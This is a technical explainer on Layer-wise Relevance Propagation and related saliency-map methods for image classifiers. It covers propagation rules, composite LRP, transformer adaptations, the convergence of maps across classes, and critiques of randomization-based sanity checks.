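The αβ-rule avoids the cancellation by dividing relevance separately among the positive contributions z⁺ and the negative contributions z⁻:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α × zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β × zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) × Rⱼ, where α − β = 1

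With α = 2 and β = 1, the stripes get 4 and the trunk gets −2. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+ rule, which removes the negative part, so the stripes get 2 and the trunk gets 0. Bach and colleagues write the formula with a plus sign and require α + β = 1, so β = 1 here is β = −1 in their notation.

The γ-rule keeps negative contributions but gives extra weight to positive ones:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ(zₖⱼ + γzₖⱼ⁺) × Rⱼ

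With γ = 1, the stripes count as 6 and the trunk as −1. These add up to 5, so the stripes' share is 6/5 × 2 = 2.4 and the trunk's is −1/5 × 2 = −0.4. Setting γ to 0 gives the z-rule, and the shares approach those of the z+ rule as γ grows.

| Rule | Stripes | Trunk | Total | Typical look when used in every layer of a deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule | 3 | −1 | 2 | Speckled, with positive and negative dots side by side |
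| ε-rule, ε = 0.5 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 | Close to the z-rule for small ε; weak contributions fade as ε grows |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2 | Between the z-rule and the z+ rule |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 | Cleaner shapes, with visible negative areas |
| z+ rule | 2 | 0 | 2 | Clean shapes, with no negative areas if the logit is positive |

The αβ-rule with α = 2 can make both the positive and the negative areas very strong. It turns each unit of relevance into 2 positive units and 1 negative unit, so the total absolute relevance can triple at every layer. After ten layers, the total could in theory reach 59,049 times the logit. In practice, shares of opposite sign cancel when they meet at the same neuron. Under the z+ rule, relevance from a positive logit stays positive at every layer, and no pixel can receive more than the logit's full value.

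### The pixel layer

A neuron's activation after a ReLU is never negative, and zero usually means that the filter did not find its pattern. A pixel value of zero is just a color. LRP therefore often uses a special rule for the step from the lowest filters to the pixels. The bounded-input rule takes account of the lowest and highest values, l and h, that a pixel xᵢ can have:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = qᵢ / Σₖ qₖ × Rⱼ, where qᵢ = xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻

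Here wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and wᵢⱼ⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. A pixel with a positive weight gets relevance for being brighter than the minimum, and one with a negative weight gets it for being darker than the maximum. If the two inputs in the example were pixels ranging from 0 to 2, q would be 3 for the one with weight 3 and −1 + 2 = 1 for the one with weight −1, so the shares would be 1.5 and 0.5.

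The rule can therefore highlight a zebra's black stripe. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a black pixel with a weight of −1 has q = 1, whereas the z-rule multiplies the weight by the pixel's value of 0 and assigns the pixel no relevance. Gu and colleagues call the first rule the zᵝ-rule, but its β is unrelated to the β in the αβ-rule.

A simpler alternative, the flat rule, gives every input the same share, so both inputs in the example get 1. It also ignores brightness, but it discards any detail finer than the patch of pixels each filter covers.

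### Why the z-rule equals gradient times input

In a network built from linear layers (including convolutions), ReLUs and max-pooling, the z-rule gives exactly the same map as gradient times input. To prove it, we show that every neuron's relevance equals its activation times the derivative of the logit S with respect to that activation:

Rⱼ = aⱼ × ∂S/∂aⱼ

This is true at the output, where the relevance is the logit itself and the derivative of the logit with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose it is true for some layer. Every active neuron j in that layer has aⱼ = zⱼ, because a ReLU does not change a positive total. The z-rule then gives neuron i in the layer below

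Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × aⱼ × ∂S/∂aⱼ = aᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × ∂S/∂aⱼ

where the sum runs over active neurons. By the chain rule, the last sum is the derivative of the logit with respect to aᵢ, so the statement is also true one layer down. Inactive neurons add nothing on either side, since their activation is zero and the ReLU blocks their gradient. In a max-pooling layer, LRP passes all relevance to the largest input, and backpropagation does the same with the gradient. Repeating the argument down to the pixels gives xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ.

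This equality still holds in a network with biases, as long as zⱼ includes them. But the pixel relevances then add up to the logit minus the relevance the biases absorbed, so conservation is no longer exact.

The z-rule therefore has the same weaknesses as gradient times input. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) adds that the ε-rule gives highly similar maps when used throughout a network.

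The gradient-based and LRP families overlap, so it is more useful to divide methods by whether they keep negative contributions at full strength or weaken or discard them. The plain gradient and the z-rule keep them. The z+ rule discards them, and Excitation Backprop, which Zhang and colleagues used on the elephant and the zebra, is the same rule. Guided Backpropagation is similar, although it removes negative gradients rather than negative contributions.

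This division also explains why LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Suppose a score is p + q, with p and q both equal to 1. If a network adds them directly, the z+ rule gives each input 1. Another network might compute u = p + 2q and v = q, then subtract v from u. Since u contributes 3 and v contributes −1, the z+ rule gives all of the score to u. It then divides this score between p and q in the ratio 1 to 2, giving them 0.67 and 1.33. The z-rule gives each input 1 in both networks, because their gradients are the same.

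### Deep Taylor Decomposition and the case for the z+ rule

Discarding negative contributions needs a justification, since a trunk does lower the zebra logit. The usual justification comes from Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its slope at a chosen point. To explain a whole logit this way, the chosen point should be a similar image with a logit of zero. Bach and colleagues found it hard to choose such an image well. The nearest one may look identical to the photograph, which makes the map uninformative. Searching along a line toward a photograph of another class will probably produce images unlike any real photograph.

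Deep Taylor Decomposition, a theory from 2017, avoids the search by expanding one neuron at a time. It assumes that a neuron's relevance equals its activation. In the example, the relevance of the zebra neuron is then

R = max(0, 3s − t)

where s is the activation of the stripe filter and t that of the trunk filter. Both are 1, so R is 2. The next step is to find nearby values of s and t that make R zero. If we lower only the inputs with positive weights, s falls from 1 to 1/3 and t stays at 1. Each input's share is the slope times the change in the input. The stripes get 3 × 2/3 = 2 and the trunk gets 0, which is the z+ rule. For pixels, the corresponding search darkens those with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights, and this produces the bounded-input rule.

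The shares depend largely on the choice of search direction. If we lowered both inputs to zero instead, R would also be zero, and the shares would be 3 × 1 = 3 and −1 × 1 = −1, which are the shares the z-rule gives. So the Taylor expansion supports the z+ rule only if we already want shares that are never negative.

Gu and colleagues object to the assumption that relevance equals activation, which they argue holds only at the last layer. In the example, both are 2 at the output neuron, but they differ one layer down. The z+ rule gives the stripe and trunk filters there relevances of 2 and 0 respectively, although each has an activation of 1. To check whether the approximation itself could be at fault, Gu and colleagues also proved that including all the higher-order terms would lead to the same rules if the assumption were true.

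The derivation would also work under the weaker assumption that relevance is activation times a constant. The same shares would follow, multiplied by that constant, which would be 2 for the stripe filter. But the factor depends on the activations of other neurons in the layer, and these generally change during the search for a zero. I think Gu and colleagues are right that the theory does not prove the z+ rule for a deep network, so support for the rule has to come from tests of its maps.

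### Composite LRP

Early applications used one rule in every layer. According to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, the z-rule gives speckled maps in deep networks, while the αβ-rule gives clean maps that are nearly the same for every class. Practitioners therefore began to use different rules in different parts of the network, an approach called composite LRP.

| Part of the network | Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
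| Fully connected layers near the output, where every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer | ε-rule with a small ε, or z-rule | Keeps the negative contributions that help to separate classes |
| Convolutional layers | αβ-rule, usually with α = 1 or 2 | Prevents speckle from building up |
| Pixel layer, sometimes with a few layers above it | Flat rule or bounded-input rule | Removes the dependence on pixel brightness |

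Another reason to avoid the αβ-rule at the output is that logits, unlike ReLU activations, can be negative, and a negative logit can reverse the signs of the whole map. Suppose a trunk contributes 1 to the elephant logit and stripes contribute −3, so the logit is −2. The z-rule correctly assigns 1 to the trunk and −3 to the stripes, but the z+ rule assigns the whole −2 to the trunk because only the trunk raised the logit. This problem matters most when a user requests a map for a class with a low predicted probability.

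The number of layers with the flat rule controls how detailed the map is. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show this with VGG-16 and a photograph of a cat and a dog. Without the flat rule, the map for "tiger cat" highlights the fur pattern. With the flat rule in all convolutional and pooling layers, it highlights the general region of the cat. The coarser map is easier to read, but it could no longer separate a copyright tag from the grass around it. The flat rule does not suit fully connected layers, because giving every neuron an equal share of the relevance would erase the information about location.

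Other layers need their own rules. Gu and colleagues divide relevance evenly among the inputs of an average-pooling layer. GoogLeNet's maps are blurrier than VGG-16's, which they attribute to GoogLeNet's few average-pooling layers. Many networks also contain batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics from training. Before running LRP, software can merge this step into a neighboring convolution without changing the network's output.

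The recipe was developed largely on networks like VGG-16, which end in several fully connected layers. ResNet-50 has only one, so the ε-rule applies only to that layer. Researchers also choose the rules more by habit than theory. *EVO-LRP* (2025) instead uses an evolutionary search, which tries many settings and keeps those that score best on measures such as faithfulness or sparseness. This makes the choice systematic, but a high score on the measure used for tuning is then weak evidence that the map is right. A search that rewards sparseness will favor sparse maps even when the classifier uses a large area of water.

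### Choosing γ

The γ-rule is an alternative for the convolutional layers, but its results depend heavily on γ. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) point out in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* that the denominator can come close to zero if γ is too small. For example, if a neuron has contributions of 1 and −2, setting γ to 1 changes them to 2 and −2, which sum to zero. In a plain ReLU network this neuron would be inactive and receive no relevance. But it can receive relevance in transformers, whose activation functions usually let some negative values through, and in ResNets, which add the outputs of some convolutions to other signals before applying a ReLU.

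A larger γ makes the problem rarer. With γ = 1,000, the negative contributions would have to be about 1,001 times the positive ones to cancel them. Binder and colleagues prove limits on the size of the relevance when the negative contributions to each neuron total less than √γ times the positive ones (10 times for γ = 100 and about 32 times for γ = 1,000). They did not check whether the networks in their experiments met this condition.

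Binder and colleagues presented *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* at the CVPR computer vision conference in June 2026. Its supplement reports an ablation test on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S and the transformer Swin-V2-Tiny. The maps were worse at identifying the pixels that mattered when γ was too low or β was too high. In an example with a tricycle and the Swin transformer, a γ of 10 was too low and 1,000 was appropriate. At γ = 1,000, the trunk in the zebra example would get a relevance of −0.0007 instead of −1, so the setting that worked for the tricycle is almost the same as the z+ rule.

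They also measured how steady the maps are. For each photograph, they made two separate sets of 25 to 100 randomly altered copies, averaged the maps within each set, rescaled the averages to the same overall size and measured the distance between them. The table shows the median distance for a squared-gradient map divided by the median distance for LRP, both on ResNet-50, so values above 1 mean that LRP was steadier.

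| LRP rule | Copies with changed colors and brightness | Copies with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| z+ rule | 2.0–2.1 | 1.1–1.2 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1,000 | 0.2–0.3 | 1.1 |
| γ-rule, γ = 100 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.7–0.9 |
| Automatically tuned γ-rule, γ = 100 | 2.0 | 1.1–1.2 |

When colors were changed, the ordinary γ-rule was several times less steady than the gradient, even at γ = 1,000. At that setting, it hardly differs from the z+ rule for most neurons, so the unsteadiness probably comes from a few neurons with denominators near zero. The automatically tuned version performed about as well as the z+ rule, which fits this explanation.

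The theory behind these experiments gives the z+ rule an advantage over gradients. Doubling all the weights in a layer doubles the gradient but leaves the z+ shares unchanged, because they are ratios. The limits that Binder and colleagues derive for the αβ-rule therefore don't depend on the size of the weights. But these limits are a very loose guide to how many copies to average. For the z+ rule, if the logit is the same for every copy, about 185 copies guarantee with 95% probability that a given pixel's average is within a tenth of the logit of its true mean. The average pixel's share in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is only about 0.002% of the logit, since there are 50,176 pixels.

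### Vision transformers

A vision transformer represents each patch of a photograph by a list of numbers called a token. An attention layer updates each token with information from the others. It compares a "query" computed from that token with a "key" computed from every token, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights that add up to one. The output for that token is the weighted average of all the tokens' "values". Both the weights and the values depend on the photograph, whereas a convolution's weights are fixed after training.

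This breaks conservation. For example, if an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 6, the output is 3, but gradient times input assigns 3 to the weight and 3 to the value, for a total of 6. LayerNorm causes the opposite error. It subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the numbers by the same positive factor leaves the result unchanged. For any function with this property, gradient times input adds up to zero.

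One repair treats the attention weights and the LayerNorm statistics as constants, which makes the layers linear so that the ordinary rules work again. However, relevance then flows only through the values, so the map shows what information the network collected but not why it attended to those patches. If a classifier attends to a patch of water because another patch contains a hull, the map may mark the water and omit the hull's role in directing attention.

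*AttnLRP* (2024) instead adapts the propagation rules to the transformer's operations. It presents this as a way to avoid the noise and low faithfulness of gradient times input while keeping the low compute of a backward pass. According to *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), AttnLRP sends relevance through the softmax and the comparison of queries and keys as well as through the values. The hull could then receive relevance for directing attention to the water. But any such method needs a convention for dividing a product between its factors. Giving each factor half restores the correct total, 3 and 3 in the example, but nothing about the product makes equal halves better than another split.

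*Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier LRP methods ignored positional encoding, the extra information transformers need about where each token belongs. Any relevance that reaches the encoding is then lost from the map, which also violates conservation. The paper proposes treating each input as a pair of a token and its position, with separate rules for several kinds of encoding. On photographs, this could matter when a watermark always appears in the same corner and the classifier has learned to use its position as well as its appearance.

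### Gradients and LRP as two games

*Playing the Network Backward* describes gradients and the αβ-rule with the same mathematics, as a game in which two players move a token backward through the network from the class score to the inputs. A player keeps the turn after moving the token along a connection with a positive weight and passes it to the opponent after one with a negative weight. Playing the game many times with random moves gives a distribution of paths. The saliency map shows how much weight these paths carry to each input, counted as negative if the opponent has the turn there.

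In the version called the Stopping Game, the players only decide at each neuron whether to stop or continue. When both play optimally, they continue through active neurons and stop at inactive ones, just as a ReLU passes or blocks a gradient. The route is random, with probabilities proportional to the sizes of the weights. In the zebra example, the token goes to the stripes with probability 3/4 and to the trunk with probability 1/4. Multiplying these by the total size of the weights, 4, gives 3 and 1, and the change of turn makes the trunk's value negative, so the result is the gradient, (3, −1).

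In the Routing Game, the players choose the route themselves and receive a bonus for keeping their choices random. With the standard bonus, the best strategy is to choose each input with a probability proportional to its contribution (activation times weight). The game treats positive and negative contributions as separate streams, and α and β set how much each stream counts. In the example, each stream has only one input, so with α = 2 and β = 1, the logit of 2 becomes 4 for the stripes and −2 for the trunk, as in the αβ-rule.

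The paper proves both results for ReLU networks. In each case the strategies form an equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone, and the equilibrium is unique except for ties at neurons with zero activation. The second result covers the whole αβ family, whereas Deep Taylor Decomposition justified only the z+ rule. The proofs show exactly what each method calculates, but they don't show that either map is the right explanation, since the researchers chose the second game's payoffs to produce the αβ-rule.

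The description also suggests new variants. A smaller bonus for randomness makes the players favor the largest contributions. If two positive contributions are 3 and 1, the players choose them with probabilities of 75% and 25% in the standard game, and 90% and 10% if the bonus is halved. The smaller bonus concentrates the map on the strongest paths, while a larger one spreads it over more of the surroundings. For vision transformers, the game holds the attention weights fixed and follows only the values, so its maps also do not show why the network attended to a particular patch.

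## Why maps for different classes can look the same

The z+ rule gives clean maps, but they can be nearly the same for every class. Gu and colleagues showed this on ImageNet validation photographs with three pretrained networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet. They used the bounded-input rule at the pixels and the z+ rule in the higher layers. For each photograph, they made one map for each of the network's top three classes and a fourth map for ten classes at once. They drew the ten at random from the network's top 100 so that the propagated score would be positive.

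On all three networks, the four maps of a photograph were almost identical and highlighted the same foreground objects. Gu and colleagues compared the maps by eye and reported no measure of the difference. A network's top three classes are often similar, such as two breeds of dog, and even an accurate method could give similar maps for classes that share most of their features. But ten randomly chosen classes should have less in common with the top class, so their map should have looked different.

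### Shared masks and pooling switches

Gu and colleagues attribute the similarity to the ReLU masks, which record which neurons were active, and the pooling switches, which record which input was the largest in each max-pooling window. The forward pass fixes both before anyone chooses a class to explain. Relevance can reach only active neurons and, in each max-pooling window, only the largest input, so the zebra and elephant logits send relevance to the same neurons and ultimately to the same pixels. Gu and colleagues also apply this argument to the plain gradient, DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation.

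The argument explains why two maps have zeros in the same places, but not why their other values agree. For example, two pixels could have relevances of 3 and 1 in the zebra map and 1 and 3 in the elephant map. The same pixels would be nonzero in both maps, but their ranking would be reversed.

### Why non-negative shares converge

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, explain the agreement by how relevance mixes as it moves down through the layers. We can describe each layer with a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the fraction of neuron j's relevance that goes to input i. The backward pass multiplies the starting relevance by one such matrix per layer. These matrices depend on the photograph but not on the class, which affects only the starting relevance. Under the z+ rule, they have no negative entries.

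Suppose each layer has one neuron over the zebra and one over the elephant. Each passes 60% of its relevance straight down and 40% to the other side, so the matrix is

A = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6]]

The zebra's relevance starts as (1, 0) and the elephant's as (0, 1). After one layer, they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After two layers, the zebra's first value is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The table compares this with a matrix that has negative entries, B = [[1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]].

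| Layers | Zebra map with A | Elephant map with A | Zebra map with B | Elephant map with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | (1.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | (2.5, −1.5) | (−1.5, 2.5) |
| 4 | (0.5008, 0.4992) | (0.4992, 0.5008) | (8.5, −7.5) | (−7.5, 8.5) |

Both matrices conserve relevance because each column sums to 1. With A, the difference between the two maps at either position shrinks to a fifth of its size in each layer and is 0.0016 after four layers. With B, it doubles in each layer and reaches 16 after four. B's negative entries keep the maps for the two classes different, but they also produce large values of opposite sign, which appear as speckle in a real map.

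After many layers, the product of the A matrices approaches [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]]. This matrix has rank 1, so all its columns are multiples of a single pattern. The result is a multiple of that pattern whatever relevance we start with. The layers near the output can change only the strength of the map or, if the multiple is negative, its sign. Software usually rescales maps before displaying them, so a user would not see the change in strength.

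Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices approaches rank 1 as the number of layers grows. Each new matrix replaces the columns of the product with mixtures of the old columns, so the columns move closer together. The proof assumes that the matrices approach a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Two non-negative columns are at right angles only when they have no nonzero entries in the same position. In the example, columns at right angles would mean that the zebra neuron and the elephant neuron send relevance to separate inputs.

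How fast the maps converge depends on the type of layer. A fully connected layer mixes relevance from the whole image at once. A convolution with 1 by 1 filters does not mix positions, so the pattern converges separately at each position. With 3 by 3 filters, which overlap, relevance spreads slightly to neighboring positions in each layer.

The theorem applies to infinitely many layers, so it cannot show that a network as shallow as VGG-16 has this problem. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated products of random non-negative matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers, treating the convolutions as 1 by 1. After seven multiplications, the product's columns were identical to within the computer's precision.

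Maps can converge even when there are some negative entries. Suppose the zebra and elephant positions each contain many filters, so that a neuron gets both positive and negative contributions from each side. In a simplified version, the positive contributions split 60 to 40 between the near and far sides, and the negative ones split evenly. The αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 then sends 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7 to the near side and 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 to the far side. Each layer therefore reduces the difference between the maps to 40% of its previous size, and after ten layers it is about 0.0001 of its original size. With α = 5 and β = 4, the near side gets 1 and the far side gets 0, so the difference does not shrink.

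### Convergence in trained networks

Sixt and colleagues used VGG-16 to make z+ maps of one photograph for two classes, "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". After they scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference was only 0.000371.

They also introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence. They replaced the relevance at a chosen upper layer with random numbers and ran the rest of the backward pass, then did the same with different random numbers. At each lower layer, they computed the cosine of the angle between the two resulting vectors, which is 1 if both point in the same direction. In convolutional layers, they did this separately at every position. They used 200 validation images and five random starts per image.

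The table gives the results for the main methods. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation on the photograph with its activation on a reference image, such as a blank or blurred one, and sends the differences back through the network.

| Method | Treatment of negative values | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z+ rule | Discards negative contributions | Converges | Converges |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | Gives them half the weight of positive ones | Converges | Converges |
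| αβ-rule, α = 5, β = 4 | Gives them nearly equal weight | Converges less strongly | Converges considerably |
| Guided Backpropagation | Discards negative gradients at each ReLU | Converges | Converges |
| z-rule | Keeps them | Does not converge | Does not converge |
| DeepLIFT | Keeps them and lets them become positive again | Does not converge | Does not converge |

Most of the converging methods reached a cosine of at least 0.99, which can still leave visible differences. In the example with matrix A, the cosine is already 0.997 after two layers, when the values 0.52 and 0.48 still differ by about 8%. The z+ rule converges much more closely, with a median cosine above 0.999999 even in a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10.

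### Randomizing the class and the weights

Sixt and colleagues then tested whether finished maps depend on the class. For each image, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen logit. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. The converging methods scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

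Their other test came from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and checked whether its maps changed. A map that stays the same after the network loses everything it learned cannot be much use for finding faults in what it learned. They randomized the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 in 17 steps, working from the output layer down to the pixels. In another version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact.

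The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, so both methods passed the test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomized. Sixt and colleagues later found that a bug in the code behind this result had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random. In their own VGG-16 tests, randomizing only the last layer still left the maps unchanged, so the method fails the test even without the bug.

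Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's layers and compared the maps before and after. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the shape of a junco, a small bird, remained visible in the maps of one photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Rank correlations between the maps' absolute values also remained high, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline probably came from the photograph, since both methods multiply by the input. A user who displays only absolute values could easily mistake such a map for a sensible explanation.

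Adebayo and colleagues trained small networks on images with shuffled labels until they had memorized over 95% of the training set. These networks did no better than chance on new images. On a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still assigned positive importance to most of the digit, although the network had learned no real connection between digits and labels. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels.

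Sixt and colleagues repeated the weight test on VGG-16, and the z+ rule and several related methods failed too. Randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a z+ map, as the rank-1 argument predicts. They therefore compared each randomized network's map with both the original map and its inverse, and kept the higher similarity. By this measure, some maps stayed nearly the same even when the team also randomized convolutional layers.

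### Why Guided Backpropagation fails and DeepLIFT does not

Guided Backpropagation applies a ReLU to the gradient during the backward pass. The pass is then no longer a simple product of matrices, so the rank-1 theorem does not cover it. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, show that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the image. They analyzed a random three-layer network first, then more realistic ones. The reconstruction comes from the ReLU in the backward pass combined with the local connections of a convolutional network.

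A patch with one bright and one dark pixel, written as (1, 0), shows how this can happen. If four filters with weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) are applied to the patch, only the first two give a positive output. When the backward signals reaching those two are both 1, the backward pass adds their weights and gives (2, 0), which has the same pattern as the patch. When the signals are 1 and −1, the sum is (0, 2), which highlights the dark pixel instead. Guided Backpropagation removes negative signals, so most of the remaining sums look something like the patch, whichever class the signals came from. Across the whole photograph, these small reconstructions combine into a picture of it.

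DeepLIFT sends positive and negative relevance back in separate streams, but relevance that passes through a negative weight switches streams. A stripe that reduces the response of a filter that counts against the zebra class can therefore count as evidence for a zebra.

Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange from DeepLIFT by passing positive relevance only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative weights. The altered method converged about as fast as the z+ rule, as the theory predicts. The product of two matrices with no positive entries has no negative entries, so each stream reduces to a product of non-negative matrices. Keeping negative relevance therefore doesn't prevent convergence by itself.

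### Masks or matrices

Plain gradients directly test the two explanations because they pass through the same ReLU masks and pooling switches as LRP. The gradient does not converge, so the masks alone do not explain why maps for different classes are nearly identical. The z-rule also sends no relevance to inactive neurons, and it does not converge either. The altered version of DeepLIFT is further evidence against the mask explanation, since changing how the method treated weights made its maps converge.

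Sixt and colleagues therefore reject the explanation by Gu and colleagues. I think they are right about why the maps are nearly identical, although masks probably still account for part of the resemblance. If no active path connects a patch of sky to the output, every class's map will be blank there. Masks thus set a minimum similarity between maps, and non-negative shares make the rest of the maps similar too.

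A map can also change with the class, but not in the way it should. Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared maps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" on a photograph of both animals. They judged that the z-rule, the αβ-rule and Guided Backpropagation each highlighted mostly the same areas for both classes. The z-rule does not converge, so its two maps have different values, but the difference is hard to see among the speckle. Gu and colleagues were therefore partly right about how gradient maps look to a user.

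### What composite LRP improves

Kohlbrenner and colleagues argue that composite LRP, which uses the z-rule or ε-rule near the output, solves the problem. For the image of the cat and the dog, its maps highlighted the animal that matched the class and gave negative relevance to evidence for the other. VGG-16 had learned to separate the two animals even though each training photograph had only one label.

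They measured localization as the share of a map's positive relevance that fell inside the box around an object of the chosen class. On PASCAL VOC 2007, they tested CaffeNet, a relatively shallow network, on about 15,000 image-class pairs. On ImageNet, they tested VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images. In the table, an object is small if its box covers at most a quarter of the image.

| Method | VOC, small objects | VOC, all objects | ImageNet, small objects | ImageNet, all objects |
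|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at the pixels | 30.7% | 53.2% | 39.7% | 71.4% |
| Composite, α = 1, no flat rule | 30.6% | 53.9% | 34.7% | 69.0% |
| z-rule throughout | 23.6% | 48.0% | 23.6% | 63.2% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 21.2% | 47.0% | 31.2% | 71.0% |
| αβ-rule throughout, α = 2 | 20.5% | 45.2% | 33.2% | 70.6% |
| z+ rule throughout | 16.3% | 40.3% | 30.6% | 69.9% |
| Equal relevance everywhere | 10.0% | 32.2% | 12.8% | 54.7% |

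VOC photographs often contain several classes, so they test class discrimination better than ImageNet photographs, which each have one labelled class. The z+ rule did worst on VOC, and composite LRP with α = 1 nearly doubled its share on small objects. On ImageNet, the same change raised the share only from 30.6% to 34.7%, and over all objects this version of composite LRP did slightly worse than the z+ rule. A method that highlights whatever object is present can do well when there is only one. But the VOC and ImageNet results come from different networks, so the number of classes per photograph may not explain the whole difference.

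The measure assumes that the classifier relies on the object. To check this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues covered either the box around the object or everything outside it with the average color. Covering the box lowered the logit more than covering the rest of the image, especially for small objects. This supports the assumption on average, though not for every photograph.

Sixt and colleagues accept that composite LRP is more sensitive to class but argue that it does not remove the problem. In VGG-16, the z-rule in the fully connected layers can send more relevance to the zebra's side of the image than to the elephant's. In the layers below, the αβ-rule makes the pattern around each position converge, so the class can make a whole region brighter or darker but can hardly change which details stand out within it. If the zebra map shows stripes and legs, a map for "horse" might show the same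 details, only fainter.

In ResNet-50, the problem still affects the whole image because every position in the last convolutional layer receives the same gradient. The last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 by 7 cells. Three consecutive 3 by 3 convolutions cover a window of that size, so even these layers mix relevance across most of the image.

### Flaws in the weight-randomization test

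In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom also developed LRP, object to ranking saliency methods by how much their maps change when the top layers' weights are randomized. They compared this randomization test with an ablation test on 1,000 ImageNet images, in which they replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants did worse than gradient methods in the randomization test but clearly better in the ablation test. Binder and colleagues attribute this disagreement to flaws in the randomization test.

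The test rewards noise. SSIM depends on the covariance between two patches, which measures whether their pixels rise and fall together:

SSIM = (2μₐμᵦ + C₁)/(μₐ² + μᵦ² + C₁) × (2σₐᵦ + C₂)/(σₐ² + σᵦ² + C₂)

Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² is its variance, σₐᵦ is the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance near zero, so their SSIM is also near zero. A program that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get an excellent score. Some of the plain gradient's good score could come from its speckle.

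The randomization test also assumes that randomizing the top half of a network changes it completely, which is often untrue. If the lower layers do not respond to grass, no classifier on top of them can use it. Binder and colleagues randomized VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, and LRP still marked a fish's outline and a golf ball while leaving the lake and the grass mostly blank.

In ResNets, much of the signal bypasses a randomized layer through skip connections. In one experiment, randomizing a single late layer of ResNet-34 left the logits strongly correlated with the originals. A faithful saliency map should therefore change little in such a case.

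Strong activations also tend to keep their influence when a network's weights are randomized. Binder and colleagues prove that, for a single neuron with random weights, if one group of inputs has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore usually dominate the output of a random classifier too, so a map that still highlights them after randomization may be correct.

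Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, also question the comparison, treating it as a problem of causal inference in which other factors can hide the effect of changing the model. On tasks they designed to remove such factors, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient did equally well.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by their SSIM scores, but Binder and colleagues accept that the test can still show whether randomization affects a map at all. Their arguments are also a much weaker defence of methods that fail the random-logit test, where the network keeps its trained weights and only the class changes. Masks and strong activations would make the cat and spaniel maps somewhat similar, but hardly identical to three decimal places. The ablation result is also weaker support for Guided Backpropagation than it seems, because most ImageNet photographs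 have one main object, and blurring it lowers the correct class's score even if the map would have highlighted the same object for any other class.

A newer test confirms that maps can fail to reflect changes in a network. *Playing the Network Backward* randomized all the layers of the transformer ViT-B/16, and the αβ-rule's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of any method compared. On VGG-16, the correlation for LRP with the ε-rule was 0.341. The ε-rule retains negative contributions, so rank-1 convergence is unlikely to explain its result. Some of the remaining structure probably comes from the photograph, as it does with gradient times input.

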